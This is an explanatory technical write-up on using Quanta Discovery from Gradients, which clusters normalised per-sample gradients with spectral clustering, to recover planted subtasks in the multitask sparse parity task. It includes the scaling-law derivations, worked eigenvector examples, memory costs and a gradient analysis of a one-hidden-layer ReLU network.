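# Clustering per-sample gradients to recover planted skills in multitask sparse parity

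## Skills, gradients and a task with a known answer

Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG) is a method for grouping a trained neural network's predictions by the learned skill they depend on. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* as part of a theory of why networks improve so regularly as they get larger.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training tunes these numbers until the function's outputs fit a large set of examples. A language model is a neural network that takes text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To do this well, it must be able to continue number sequences, close quotation marks, recall facts and do many other things. Nobody wrote these abilities into the parameters by hand or has a complete list of them.

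That makes it hard to grade any method that claims to produce the list. A person can judge whether the groups look sensible, but has no correct list to compare them with. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes the same problem with sparse autoencoders, another tool for analyzing networks. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Since nobody knows the true directions in a language model, researchers rely on indirect measures of quality. Chanin checked some of these measures on artificial data with 16,384 built-in features. At some settings, one measure gave higher scores to autoencoders that had recovered the features less well.

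QDG needs the same kind of check, on data with planted skills. A planted skill is one the experimenter builds into the data, so the correct grouping of the examples is known before clustering starts.

### The gradient of a single example

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. The loss is close to zero when the network gives the right answer a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. The per-sample gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss on one example changes as that parameter changes. An entry is zero if a small change to its parameter has no effect on the prediction. Ordinary training averages the gradients over a batch of examples and moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the average.

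Suppose a network has only four parameters, and three examples have these gradients:

- A: (0.5, 0.4, 0, 0)
- B: (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0)
- C: (0, 0, 0.2, −0.7)

A small training step on A alone changes the first two parameters. This also lowers the loss on B, which depends on the same two parameters in much the same way, and leaves the loss on C unchanged. To a first approximation, a step of size $\eta$ on A changes the loss on another sample by $-\eta$ times the dot product of the two samples' gradients. That dot product is 0.42 for A and B and zero for A and C. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) applies the same idea to gradients of the network's output, and defines two inputs as similar to the degree that a training step on one also changes the output on the other.

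Michaud and colleagues extend this to skills, reasoning that if a network uses the same internal module for two predictions, both gradients should have sizeable, similar entries for that module's parameters and near-zero entries for those of irrelevant modules. If it uses different modules, the gradients should overlap little. They describe gradient similarity as a crude proxy for shared mechanism. It could miss a shared module when two examples pull its parameters in opposite directions, and it could wrongly suggest one when two distinct modules share parameters. Only an experiment can show how much this matters in a trained network.

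### The quantization hypothesis

QDG also presupposes that there are separate skills to find. Michaud and colleagues set this out as the quantization hypothesis, a name they took from Max Planck's discrete packets of energy. It has three parts:

1. Many prediction problems break down into a countable set of skills or pieces of knowledge, the quanta. A network has either learned a given quantum or it has not, and its performance depends on which ones it has.
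2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which puts them in a natural learning order. A larger or longer-trained network gets further along the same sequence.
3. The frequencies with which predictions call on the quanta follow a power law.

These are informal conjectures, and Michaud and colleagues regard the first as probably the riskiest. Language models often improve gradually, and the researchers concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the hypothesis treats skills as independent, additive contributions and leaves out how one skill builds on another. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) still uses the hypothesis to explain why a more expressive type of language model should reach a lower loss on the same budget.

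How well grouping can work depends on how many quanta a single prediction needs. Michaud and colleagues borrow two terms from genetics. A monogenic example is one whose prediction depends on a single quantum, much as cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene. A polygenic example depends on several. When they compared language models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size. On most tokens it fell at several sizes, which would make those tokens polygenic under the hypothesis. They did not repeat the training runs at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

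### From skill frequencies to a loss curve

The third part of the hypothesis has a consequence that experimenters can measure. Number the quanta 1, 2, 3 and so on from the most used to the least used, and let $p_k$ be the share of examples that need quantum $k$. The power law is

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

where the constant $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ only makes the shares add up to one. Assume that every example is monogenic, and that its loss is $b$ before the network learns the relevant quantum and $a$ afterwards. Once the network has learned the first $n$ quanta, its average loss is

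$$L_n = a\sum_{k\le n} p_k + b\sum_{k>n} p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k .$$

The first term, $a$, is the floor that the network would reach with every quantum learned. The excess above the floor is proportional to the combined frequency of the quanta still missing, and an integral gives the size of that tail:

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

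So the excess loss falls approximately as $n^{-\alpha}$. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) prove that the exact sum lies between $(n+1)^{-\alpha}/\alpha$ and $n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.4$ and $n = 100$, these bounds differ by about 0.4%. At that $\alpha$, doubling a network's number of quanta leaves 76% of its excess loss, and multiplying it by ten leaves 40%.

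On logarithmic axes, the frequency of the quanta against their rank is a line of slope $-(\alpha+1)$, and the excess loss against $n$ is a line of slope $-\alpha$. We can therefore use the measured loss exponent to predict how fast the skill frequencies should fall with rank. If clusters of examples are quanta, their sizes should fall at the same rate.

Nobody can count $n$ directly in a language model, so the theory has to relate it to parameter count, dataset size and training steps. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to the parameter count and the loss exponent for parameters is again $\alpha$. If the network needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn a quantum, $n$ grows as the dataset size to the power $1/(\alpha+1)$, and the loss exponent for data is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. The same exponent holds for training steps if the time to learn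 a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. The assumption that the losses $a$ and $b$ are the same for every quantum matters less, because Michaud and colleagues tried other choices and got either the same power law or one with a logarithmic correction.

### Multitask sparse parity

Michaud and colleagues designed an artificial task to test the theory in a setting where its assumptions might hold. The parity of a set of bits is their sum modulo 2, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. In the older sparse parity problem, the network receives a string of $n$ random bits and must output the parity of a small fixed subset. The input does not indicate which positions are in the subset. Multitask sparse parity combines many such problems in one dataset.

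The experimenter first picks a random subset $S_i$ of the positions 1 to $n$ for each subtask $i$. All the subsets have the same size, written $m$ here because $k$ already stands for rank. Each input has one control bit per subtask, exactly one of which is 1 (one-hot coding), followed by $n$ task bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If control bit $i$ is 1, the correct answer is the parity of the task bits at the positions in $S_i$. The probability that control bit $i$ is 1 is proportional to $i^{-(\alpha+1)}$, a Zipf distribution, so the subtasks have the frequencies that quanta have under the hypothesis.

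A version with three subtasks, five task bits and subsets of two is small enough to do by hand. Let the subsets be $S_1 = \{1,4\}$, $S_2 = \{2,5\}$ and $S_3 = \{1,3\}$, and take the input 010 11001. The second control bit is on, so only task bits 2 and 5 count. Both are 1, their sum is 2, and the answer is 0. Flipping task bit 5 would change the answer to 1, while flipping task bit 1, 3 or 4 would change nothing. With the same task bits and a different control bit, the answer can differ:

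| Control bits | Subset that counts | Task bits at those positions | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | {1, 4} | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 010 | {2, 5} | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 001 | {1, 3} | 1, 0 | 1 |

With $\alpha = 0.4$, the three subtasks would make up about 63%, 24% and 13% of the data. Knowing only some of the bits in a subset does not help with prediction. For example, someone who knows that bit 2 matters in the second subtask but has not found bit 5 can do no better than chance.

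### Abrupt subtasks, smooth average

In their main experiments, Michaud and colleagues used 500 subtasks, 100 task bits and subsets of three bits, with $\alpha = 0.4$. The most common subtask then appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest, which appears roughly once in each training batch of 20,000 inputs. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and tracked the loss on each subtask separately. The loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped. The drops came at different times, mostly earlier for more common subtasks, and the average loss over all subtasks declined smoothly. Networks also solved more subtasks when they were larger or trained on more data, and each subtask had a rough threshold for network size and for dataset size.

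Minniti and colleagues later saw the same pattern in a variant with 64 subtasks and subsets of two. The drop in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times broader than the drop on the median subtask. The rank correlation between a subtask's frequency and when the network learned it was −0.80, and between −0.63 and −0.77 in four further runs, so frequency explains much of the order but not all of it. They also trained a network on tasks that each combine two parities. The loss on a highlighted task fell in two steps with a plateau between them, as expected for a polygenic example.

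*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why learning is so sudden. It replaces the network with a simpler model that has the parity functions built in and only has to learn how strongly to use each. The strength of a skill is the product of two parameters, each of which grows at a rate proportional to the other. Growth is therefore slow while both are small, speeds up as they increase, and stops when the skill reaches full strength. This produces an S-shaped curve, which rises faster for more frequent skills. After fitting one constant to a network trained on a single skill, Nam and colleagues could predict when a two-layer network would learn each of five skills. The constant accounts for the extra time a real network needs to discover the parity functions.

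The exact exponents fit less well. Michaud and colleagues expected the time to learn a subtask to vary as $p^{-1}$, where $p$ is its frequency, but measured about $p^{-0.81}$, so rare subtasks were learned sooner than predicted. The loss fell with training steps at an exponent of about 0.45, where the formula gives 0.29. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reran the task with several settings of Adam, a standard training algorithm, and the predicted relation between loss exponents and skill frequencies did not hold precisely at any of them. Estimating skill frequencies from a loss curve is therefore somewhat unreliable even on this task. The estimate is unnecessary for parity, where the experimenter chose the frequencies, but for language there is no other starting point.

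### What there is to recover

Multitask sparse parity provides a known grouping and a known frequency curve for a clustering method to recover. The control bit on each input identifies the single subtask it belongs to, so all examples are monogenic by construction. The experimenter sets the slope of the frequency curve to $-(\alpha+1)$, or −1.4 in the experiments above. Because the network learns each subtask either almost completely or hardly at all, the experimenter can also restrict the test to inputs that the network has clearly learned to solve.

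The known subtask labels are a limited check on QDG because they describe the data rather than the network. The task doesn't force a network to keep its subtasks in separate sets of neurons. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained networks on a compositional version of the task and found that subtasks were often entangled. If QDG mixed up two parity subtasks, the clustering could be wrong, or the network could actually use the same parameters for both.

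The task is also much easier than language because its skills are discrete, independent and labelled. Success on it would be a calibration point for the easy case, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) puts it when discussing a similar toy model for sparse autoencoders.

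## How the clustering procedure works

The quantization hypothesis doesn't come with a list of quanta. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* counts this as a practical drawback, since researchers have to find the quanta after training, with a separate method. QDG, one such method, puts each example into one of $k$ clusters. (From here on, $k$ is the cluster count, which the user chooses in advance.) It has six steps:

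1. Choose examples that the network already predicts well.
2. Compute the loss gradient of each example.
3. Divide each gradient by its length.
4. Compute the cosine of the angle between every two gradients.
5. Convert the cosines to angular similarities between 0 and 1.
6. Run spectral clustering on the table of similarities.

### Choosing the examples

For their language model, Michaud and colleagues kept only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so they kept tokens to which the model gave a probability above about 90%. For the parity network, they kept inputs with a loss of almost zero.

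Michaud and colleagues clustered only examples with a very low loss, for two reasons. First, if a network cannot solve an example, it has no mechanism for solving it, so there is nothing to group the example by. The example still has a gradient, often a large one, but this gradient shows which changes would help the network, not which skill it already uses. Second, they suspected that low-loss examples are more likely to be monogenic, meaning that each depends on one quantum. QDG assumes this when it gives every example exactly one label. Michaud and colleagues call the assumption "likely unrealistic" for language, but it holds by construction for parity.

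The filter also limits what QDG can find. In language models, tokens with a loss near zero are the most common kind, but most of the average loss comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. QDG therefore examines the predictions that have the least effect on the scaling curve the theory is meant to explain.

### Gradients and their directions

The gradient of example $i$, with input $x_i$ and correct answer $y_i$, is

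$$g_i = \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network and $\theta$ is the list of its parameters. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, gives all the entries in one backward pass through the network.

For the parity network, Michaud and colleagues used the gradients of all parameters. For the language model, they left out the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back, because those layers have many parameters and their gradients may reflect the input and output tokens more than the computation in between. They also left out the layer norm parameters, which rescale activity between layers, because these had seemed less informative in toy experiments.

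The length of a gradient depends heavily on the network's confidence. If the network gives the correct answer probability $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that answer's score is $-(1-p)$, which is −0.01 at 99% confidence and −0.09 at 91%. Two examples that use the same skill in the same way could therefore have gradients that differ ninefold in length. Dividing each gradient by its length keeps only its direction, $\hat g_i = g_i/\lVert g_i\rVert$.

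The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. In the earlier example with four parameters, the gradients (0.5, 0.4, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0) have lengths of 0.64 and 0.67 and a dot product of 0.42. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.98, so the angle is about 12 degrees.

With the normalised gradients of $N$ examples as the rows of a matrix $A$, a single matrix product gives all the cosines:

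$$C = AA^\top .$$

Entry $C_{ij}$ of the matrix is the cosine similarity between the gradients for examples $i$ and $j$. With $N$ examples, the matrix is $N \times N$, regardless of how many parameters the network has.

### From cosines to similarities

Cosines range from −1 to 1, and spectral clustering needs similarities that are never negative. Varoquaux, Cheung and colleagues, in *Algorithms for spectral clustering*, the source code that QDG relies on, note that the program does not check for this. Someone who passed it raw cosines could get a meaningless result without an error message. QDG avoids the problem by converting each cosine to an angular similarity:

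$$\hat C_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\arccos(C_{ij})}{\pi}.$$

The arccosine turns the cosine back into an angle, and the rest of the formula rescales the angle so that 0 degrees becomes 1 and 180 degrees becomes 0.

| Cosine | Angle | Angular similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 36.9° | 0.795 |
| 0.2 | 78.5° | 0.564 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.5 |
| −0.2 | 101.5° | 0.436 |

The conversion keeps the order of the cosines, so examples with opposing gradients count as less similar than unrelated ones. But unrelated examples, whose gradients are perpendicular, get a similarity of 0.5 instead of 0, and over thousands of examples these similarities have a large total. Suppose one of 10,000 examples has a similarity of 0.8 to each of 20 others that use the same skill, and is unrelated to the remaining 9,979. Its similarities to the 20 total 16, and its similarities to the rest total about 4,990.

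### Spectral clustering

Spectral clustering treats the examples as nodes in a graph, with each pair joined by an edge weighted by their similarity $w_{ij}$. A good clustering divides the graph into $k$ parts so that edge weights are high within parts and low between them.

*A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) explains that minimizing only the total weight of the lines between the parts often splits off a single node. The normalized cut avoids this by dividing the weight that leaves each part by the total weight of all lines attached to its nodes. This ratio can be understood through a random walker who picks each next example with probability proportional to its similarity to the current one. The ratio is the chance that a walker inside a cluster leaves it on the next step, so the walker rarely leaves a good cluster.

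In QDG's graph, the walker nearly always leaves its group because many lines have weight 0.5. The chance of staying is 0.32% for the group of 21 examples above and would be 0.20% for 21 unrelated examples. The clustering has to detect differences this small.

Nobody knows an efficient way to find the partition with the smallest normalised cut. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem, in which each example gets a set of numbers instead of a yes-or-no membership. The calculation starts with the degree of each example, $d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$, which is the sum of its similarities. With $W$ as the matrix of similarities and $D$ as the matrix that has the degrees on its diagonal, the normalised Laplacian is

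$$L_{\mathrm{rw}} = I - D^{-1}W .$$

The matrix $L_{\mathrm{rw}}$ acts on a vector containing one number for each example. Multiplying the vector by $D^{-1}W$ replaces each number with a weighted average of the other examples' numbers, in which similar examples count for more. Multiplying by $L_{\mathrm{rw}}$ subtracts that average from each number.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, called its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors of $L_{\mathrm{rw}}$ with small eigenvalues assign similar numbers to similar examples. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and its eigenvector assigns the same number to every example. The next few eigenvectors separate the groups.

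The algorithm takes the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues (the leading eigenvectors), which give each example $k$ coordinates. It then groups the resulting points with k-means. This simpler algorithm starts with $k$ centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The result can depend on the starting centres. According to scikit-learn's reference page for *sklearn.cluster.spectral_clustering*, the function that QDG uses, it tries 10 random starts by default and keeps the most compact result.

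The method works perfectly when examples with different skills have a similarity of exactly 0. The graph then has $k$ separate pieces, the eigenvalue 0 occurs $k$ times, and all the examples in a piece map to the same point. Von Luxburg shows that the points stay close to these positions when the similarities between groups are small but not 0, provided the gap between eigenvalues $k$ and $k+1$ is large enough. In general, nothing guarantees that the result is close to the best partition.

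QDG's graph is far from this ideal. Von Luxburg's first recommendation is to connect each point only to its nearest neighbours. Von Luxburg considers a fully connected graph useful only if the similarity measure itself picks out local neighbourhoods, for example by falling to nearly 0 for distant points. Angular similarity does not fall that far. But a uniform background is less harmful than it looks, because if all examples have the same degree, adding a constant to every similarity changes the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors.

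### Six examples by hand

Suppose that examples 1, 2 and 3 use one skill and examples 4, 5 and 6 use another. Examples 3 and 6 are less typical of their groups, and their gradients overlap a little with each other. The angular similarities are as follows (an example's similarity to itself plays no part here, so the diagonal counts as 0):

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
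| 1 | – | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | – | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | – | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | – |

Every row adds up to 3, so all six degrees are 3, and $D^{-1}W$ is the table divided by 3. The two leading eigenvectors of the Laplacian are

- (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 0, and
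- (1, 1, 0.73, −1, −1, −0.73), with eigenvalue 1.018.

We can check the second one on example 1. The weighted average of the other examples' numbers is

$$\frac{0.8(1) + 0.7(0.73) - 0.5(1 + 1 + 0.73)}{3} \approx -0.018 .$$

Subtracting this from example 1's own number gives 1.018, which is 1.018 times the original number, as it should be.

For $k = 2$, each example's coordinates are its entries in these two vectors. The first coordinate is the same for all six examples, so only the second matters. Suppose k-means starts badly, with its centres on examples 1 and 3, at 1 and 0.73. Examples 1 and 2 go to the first centre and the other four to the second. The second centre then moves to the average of 0.73, −1, −1 and −0.73, which is −0.5. Example 3 is now closer to the first centre, so it switches. The centres move to 0.91 and −0.91, no more examples switch, and the final clusters are {1, 2,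 3} and {4, 5, 6}.

Subtracting 0.5 from every similarity outside the diagonal removes the graph's background. This leaves the eigenvectors and the clusters unchanged, but lowers the second eigenvalue from 1.018 to 0.107, while the first and third stay at 0 and 1.2. The difference matters for the eigengap heuristic, a common way of choosing $k$ by finding where the eigenvalues jump. Without the background, the largest jump comes after the second eigenvalue, which correctly suggests two clusters. With the background, it comes after the first, which suggests a single cluster. The problem is worse with 10,000 examples, because a skill with about 20 examples has an eigenvalue of around 0.999, barely below those of pure noise.

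So the user has to choose $k$ in some other way, and a wrong choice can mix skills. With $k = 3$, the clustering also uses the next eigenvector, (1, 1, −2, 1, 1, −2), and k-means puts examples 3 and 6 together in a third cluster although they use different skills. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues used several variants of QDG to find behaviors of a language model, and chose the $k$ that gave the most clusters with more than one example. Michaud and colleagues ran the clustering for many values of $k$.

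### Reading skill frequencies from cluster sizes

Michaud and colleagues also wanted to know how often the network uses each skill. If the examples are a random sample of the data and each cluster is one skill, the size of a cluster is proportional to the frequency of its skill. The rank-frequency curve plots cluster size against rank, from largest to smallest, with both axes logarithmic. Under the quantization hypothesis, it should be a straight line of slope $-(\alpha+1)$.

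In a random sample of 10,000 parity inputs with 500 subtasks and $\alpha = 0.4$, perfect clusters would contain about 3,450 examples at rank 1, 137 at rank 10 and 5 or 6 at rank 100. Each tenfold increase in rank divides the size by about 25, which gives a slope of −1.4 on a log-log plot. The sampling assumption is safer here than in language because a network that has learned a parity subtask solves nearly all of its inputs, so the loss filter doesn't change the relative frequencies of the learned subtasks. In text, a network may apply a skill confidently in some contexts and less confidently in others, and the filter would then change the skill's apparent frequency.

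The curve also depends on $k$, because the cluster sizes add up to the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the average cluster has 100 examples at $k = 100$ and 10 at $k = 1{,}000$. Michaud and colleagues therefore plotted the curves for many values of $k$ together. The slope of the curves' outer boundary, called the envelope, over a chosen range of ranks is QDG's estimate of the power law. The researchers preferred this slope to that of a single curve because it was steadier in a simulation with known frequencies.

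Neighbouring points on the envelope can come from clusterings with different values of $k$, so the cluster sizes along it need not add up to the number of examples. The envelope can give an estimate of the slope, but not a list of skills with their frequencies.

### Memory and time

The expensive part of QDG is storing and comparing the gradients. Michaud and colleagues used the smallest model of the Pythia family, a set of open language models, because it has only 19 million parameters outside its embedding layers. With 10,000 examples and four bytes per number (32-bit precision), the gradients fill

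$$10{,}000 \times 19{,}000{,}000 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 760 \text{ GB}.$$

Michaud and colleagues used an Nvidia A100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The similarity matrix has 100 million entries and takes up only 0.4 GB. One can build it in pieces by loading or recomputing two blocks of gradients at a time and keeping only their cosines. This still requires a cosine for each of about 50 million pairs of examples, and each cosine takes 19 million multiplications. The researchers needed a few hours to compute the matrix and did so only a handful of times.

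The parity network needs much less memory. It has 600 inputs and 500 hidden neurons, which give it about 300,000 parameters, so 10,000 gradients take up about 12 GB.

A model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as much storage for its gradients, and ten times as many examples produce a hundred times as many pairs to compare. Michaud and colleagues describe QDG as "neither very principled nor scalable".

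### Random projections and k-means

Marks and colleagues wanted to cluster 100,000 examples by their gradients in Pythia-70M, which has about 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. The gradients would have filled 7.6 terabytes, and the similarity matrix would have had 10 billion entries. They considered spectral clustering intractable at this size, so they compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers and ran k-means directly on the compressed gradients, without a similarity matrix.

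A sparse random projection compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix $R$ with one row per parameter and 30,000 columns. Each entry of $R$ is nonzero with probability 32/30,000, and a nonzero entry is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Each of the 30,000 resulting numbers is therefore a sum of randomly chosen gradient entries with random signs, and each parameter contributes to about 32 of these sums. The compressed gradients of all 100,000 examples fit into 12 GB.

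Such a crude mixture still roughly preserves angles, because the random signs cancel on average. Let $g$ and $h$ be two gradients, and let $u$ and $v$ be their compressed versions. Their entries in column $j$ are $u_j = \sum_i R_{ij} g_i$ and $v_j = \sum_i R_{ij} h_i$. The product $u_j v_j$ contains terms that combine two different parameters, and terms that combine a parameter with itself. The first kind are positive as often as negative and average to 0. In the second kind the sign is squared and disappears, so that on average

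$$\mathbb{E}[u_j v_j] = \frac{32}{30{,}000}\sum_i g_i h_i .$$

Summing over all 30,000 columns gives $\mathbb{E}[u \cdot v] = 32\,(g \cdot h)$. Setting $h = g$ shows that squared lengths also grow by a factor of 32 on average. The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, so the factor cancels.

Any single projection deviates from these averages. For two perpendicular gradients spread over many parameters, the cosine after projection typically differs from 0 by about $1/\sqrt{30{,}000}$, or 0.006. This error is harmless if examples with a shared skill have cosines of 0.2 or more, but it would hide a much weaker similarity. The error can be larger if a few parameters dominate both gradients.

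K-means compares vectors by distance. For vectors of length one, this is equivalent to comparing angles, since the squared distance between two vectors at an angle $\varphi$ is $2 - 2\cos\varphi$. Without normalisation, the clusters also depend on the lengths of the gradients, which the network's confidence affects.

K-means, which doesn't use the graph, represents each cluster by its centre and works best on compact, rounded groups. Spectral clustering can also find groups with irregular shapes, such as nested rings. The two methods can therefore divide the same gradients differently. Michaud and colleagues ran their parity test with spectral clustering, so the result doesn't automatically apply to k-means.

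## What the mathematics predicts for gradients in the parity network

Spectral clustering can only find subtasks that show up in the table of gradient similarities. The parity network has one hidden layer, so its gradient is simple enough for us to work out by hand what that table should look like. Michaud and colleagues don't give this calculation in their paper. The calculation makes predictions from a description of the network, and an experiment could contradict them.

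### The network

Each of the parity network's 500 hidden neurons is a rectified linear unit (ReLU). Neuron $j$ multiplies each input $x_i$ (0 or 1) by a weight $W_{ji}$, sums the results, and adds a bias $b_j$. Its output $h_j$ is this total if positive and 0 otherwise. The indicator $1_j$ is 1 if the neuron is active, meaning its total is positive, and 0 if it is not.

Michaud and colleagues trained the network with cross-entropy loss but don't state how many output units it had. The name of the loss doesn't determine the number, because the University of Toronto's *CSC321 Tutorial 4* lists two versions in PyTorch, a common programming library, one for problems with two classes and one for problems with more. We assume two output units, one for each answer, and biases in both layers. A single output unit would change only constant factors in what follows.

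Each output unit produces a score, and the network prefers the answer with the higher score. The difference between the scores for answers 1 and 0 is

$$f = \sum_j d_j h_j + \text{constant}, \qquad d_j = V_{1j} - V_{0j},$$

where $V_{1j}$ and $V_{0j}$ are the weights from neuron $j$ to the two output units. Let $s$ be $+1$ if the correct answer is 1 and $-1$ if it is 0. The loss is then $\ln(1+e^{-sf})$, and the chain rule gives its gradient:

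$$g = -s\,q\,\nabla f, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{sf}}.$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong answer. So the loss gradient is the gradient of $f$ scaled by $q$, with a sign that depends on the correct answer.

### The inner product of two gradients

For two examples, with a prime marking the second, the inner product is $g \cdot g' = qq'\,ss'\,(\nabla f \cdot \nabla f')$. The last factor is a sum over all the parameters, which fall into four groups:

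| Parameters | Entries of $\nabla f$ | Contribution to $\nabla f\cdot\nabla f'$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output weights $V_{1j}$ and $V_{0j}$ | $h_j$ and $-h_j$ | $2\,h\cdot h'$ |
| Output biases | $1$ and $-1$ | $2$ |
| Hidden biases $b_j$ | $d_j 1_j$ | $\sum_j d_j^2\,1_j 1'_j$ |
| Hidden weights $W_{ji}$ | $d_j 1_j x_i$ | $(x\cdot x')\sum_j d_j^2\,1_j 1'_j$ |

An output weight multiplies $h_j$, so a small increase in it changes $f$ in proportion to $h_j$. There are two such weights per neuron, with opposite signs, and both signs disappear in the product. Raising a hidden bias raises the neuron's output by the same amount if the neuron is active, which changes $f$ by $d_j$ times that amount. If the neuron is inactive, a small change does nothing. A hidden weight works like a hidden bias, except that the input $x_i$ multiplies its effect. Adding up the four contributions gives

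$$g\cdot g' = qq'\,ss'\Big[\,2\,h\cdot h' + 2 + (x\cdot x' + 1)\sum_j d_j^2\,1_j 1'_j\Big].$$

Normalising the gradients removes $q$ and $q'$ completely. The cosine therefore depends only on the two answers and on the bracket.

### The control bit hardly matters directly

The product $x\cdot x'$ counts the positions where both inputs have a 1. A task bit is 1 in both with probability 1/4, so 100 task bits contribute 25 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The control bits add 1 if the two examples belong to the same subtask and 0 otherwise, so the average is 26 within a subtask and 25 across subtasks. This difference is less than a quarter of the task bits' standard deviation.

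The bit that defines the subtask therefore has almost no direct effect on the similarity, but it can have a large indirect effect because each control bit has its own weight into every hidden neuron. A strongly negative weight can keep a neuron off throughout a subtask, and a positive weight can turn it on. If QDG separates the subtasks, it must do so mainly through the active hidden neurons, which enter the formula through $h\cdot h'$ and the sum over $1_j1'_j$.

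The weights leaving control bit $i$ have a nonzero gradient only on examples from subtask $i$, so the gradients of the control-bit weights are exactly perpendicular for examples from different subtasks. Clustering these gradients alone would give a much better score, but it would defeat the purpose because it would amount to reading the subtask label off the input.

### A subtask solved by three neurons

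A small hand-built network illustrates the role of the hidden neurons. Let $t$ be the number of ones among the three bits that count in a subtask. Three neurons can output $t$, $t-1$ and $t-2$, each replaced by 0 if negative. Multiplying these outputs by 1, −2 and 2 and adding them gives 0, 1, 0, 1 for $t = 0, 1, 2, 3$, which is the parity. Subtracting ½ and multiplying by a large constant turns this into a confident $f$. Each neuron also has a weight of 3 from its own control bit and a bias lowered by 3, which switches it off in other subtasks.

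Consider two examples from this subtask, one with $t=1$ and one with $t=3$. Only the first neuron is active on the former, while all three are active on the latter. The values of $d_j^2$ are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 4, so the sum over neurons is 1 for the pair, 1 for the first example with itself and 9 for the second with itself. That gives a ratio of $1/\sqrt{1\times 9}$, or 1/3. The input factor $x\cdot x'+1$ is about 27 for the pair and about 52 for an example with itself, which contributes another factor of about 0.52. The cosine is therefore about 0.17. (The terms from the output layer are negligible here because the $d_j$ are large.)

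Even two examples that activate exactly the same neurons have a cosine similarity of only about 0.52 in this network (an angular similarity of 0.67), because their irrelevant task bits differ. We should therefore expect at most moderate similarities within subtasks wherever the hidden-weight term dominates.

Examples with $t=0$ are a worse problem because none of the three neurons is active, so only the output biases have a nonzero gradient. If every subtask worked this way, all the $t=0$ examples, an eighth of the data, would have gradients in the same direction up to sign, and the signs would also agree because the answer is always 0. QDG would put these examples in one cluster regardless of subtask.

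Trained networks may learn other solutions. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) found that a few neurons came to dominate the predictions of a trained parity network. Their number matched the size of a disjunctive normal form circuit, which checks the input against a list of the patterns that have the answer 1. For three bits, the list is 100, 010, 001 and 111. If a separate neuron detected each pattern, examples of the same subtask with different patterns would share no active neurons, and QDG could split the subtask by pattern. The evidence for this mechanism is indirect because it rests on the number of neurons.

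### Shared neurons

Clustering would be much easier if every subtask had its own neurons, but a network with 500 hidden neurons has too few. A single ReLU neuron can't compute the parity of three bits, because thresholding its output divides the inputs with a flat boundary, and no flat boundary separates the inputs with odd parity from those with even parity. Each subtask therefore needs at least two neurons, so at most 250 subtasks could have their own, and a network that has learned more than 250 must share some neurons among subtasks.

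When subtasks share neurons, the gradients of examples from different subtasks become more similar. Suppose two such examples have the same answer and half of their active neurons, weighted by $d_j^2$, are the same. If the hidden-weight term dominates, their cosine is about $0.5 \times 26/52 = 0.25$. Chance variation in the task bits typically moves this by about 0.04 in either direction. The gradients are therefore not close to perpendicular, but the subtasks can still be separated if examples within each one share clearly more than half of their neurons.

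Michaud and colleagues found in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the entanglement between tasks varied across training runs. They removed as many neurons as they could while keeping one combined parity task recoverable. In many runs, a little retraining also brought back some performance on a second, unrelated task. In other runs, the pruning separated the two tasks cleanly. They used a different parity task and a deeper network, but their result is a reason to run QDG on several trained networks before drawing conclusions from one.

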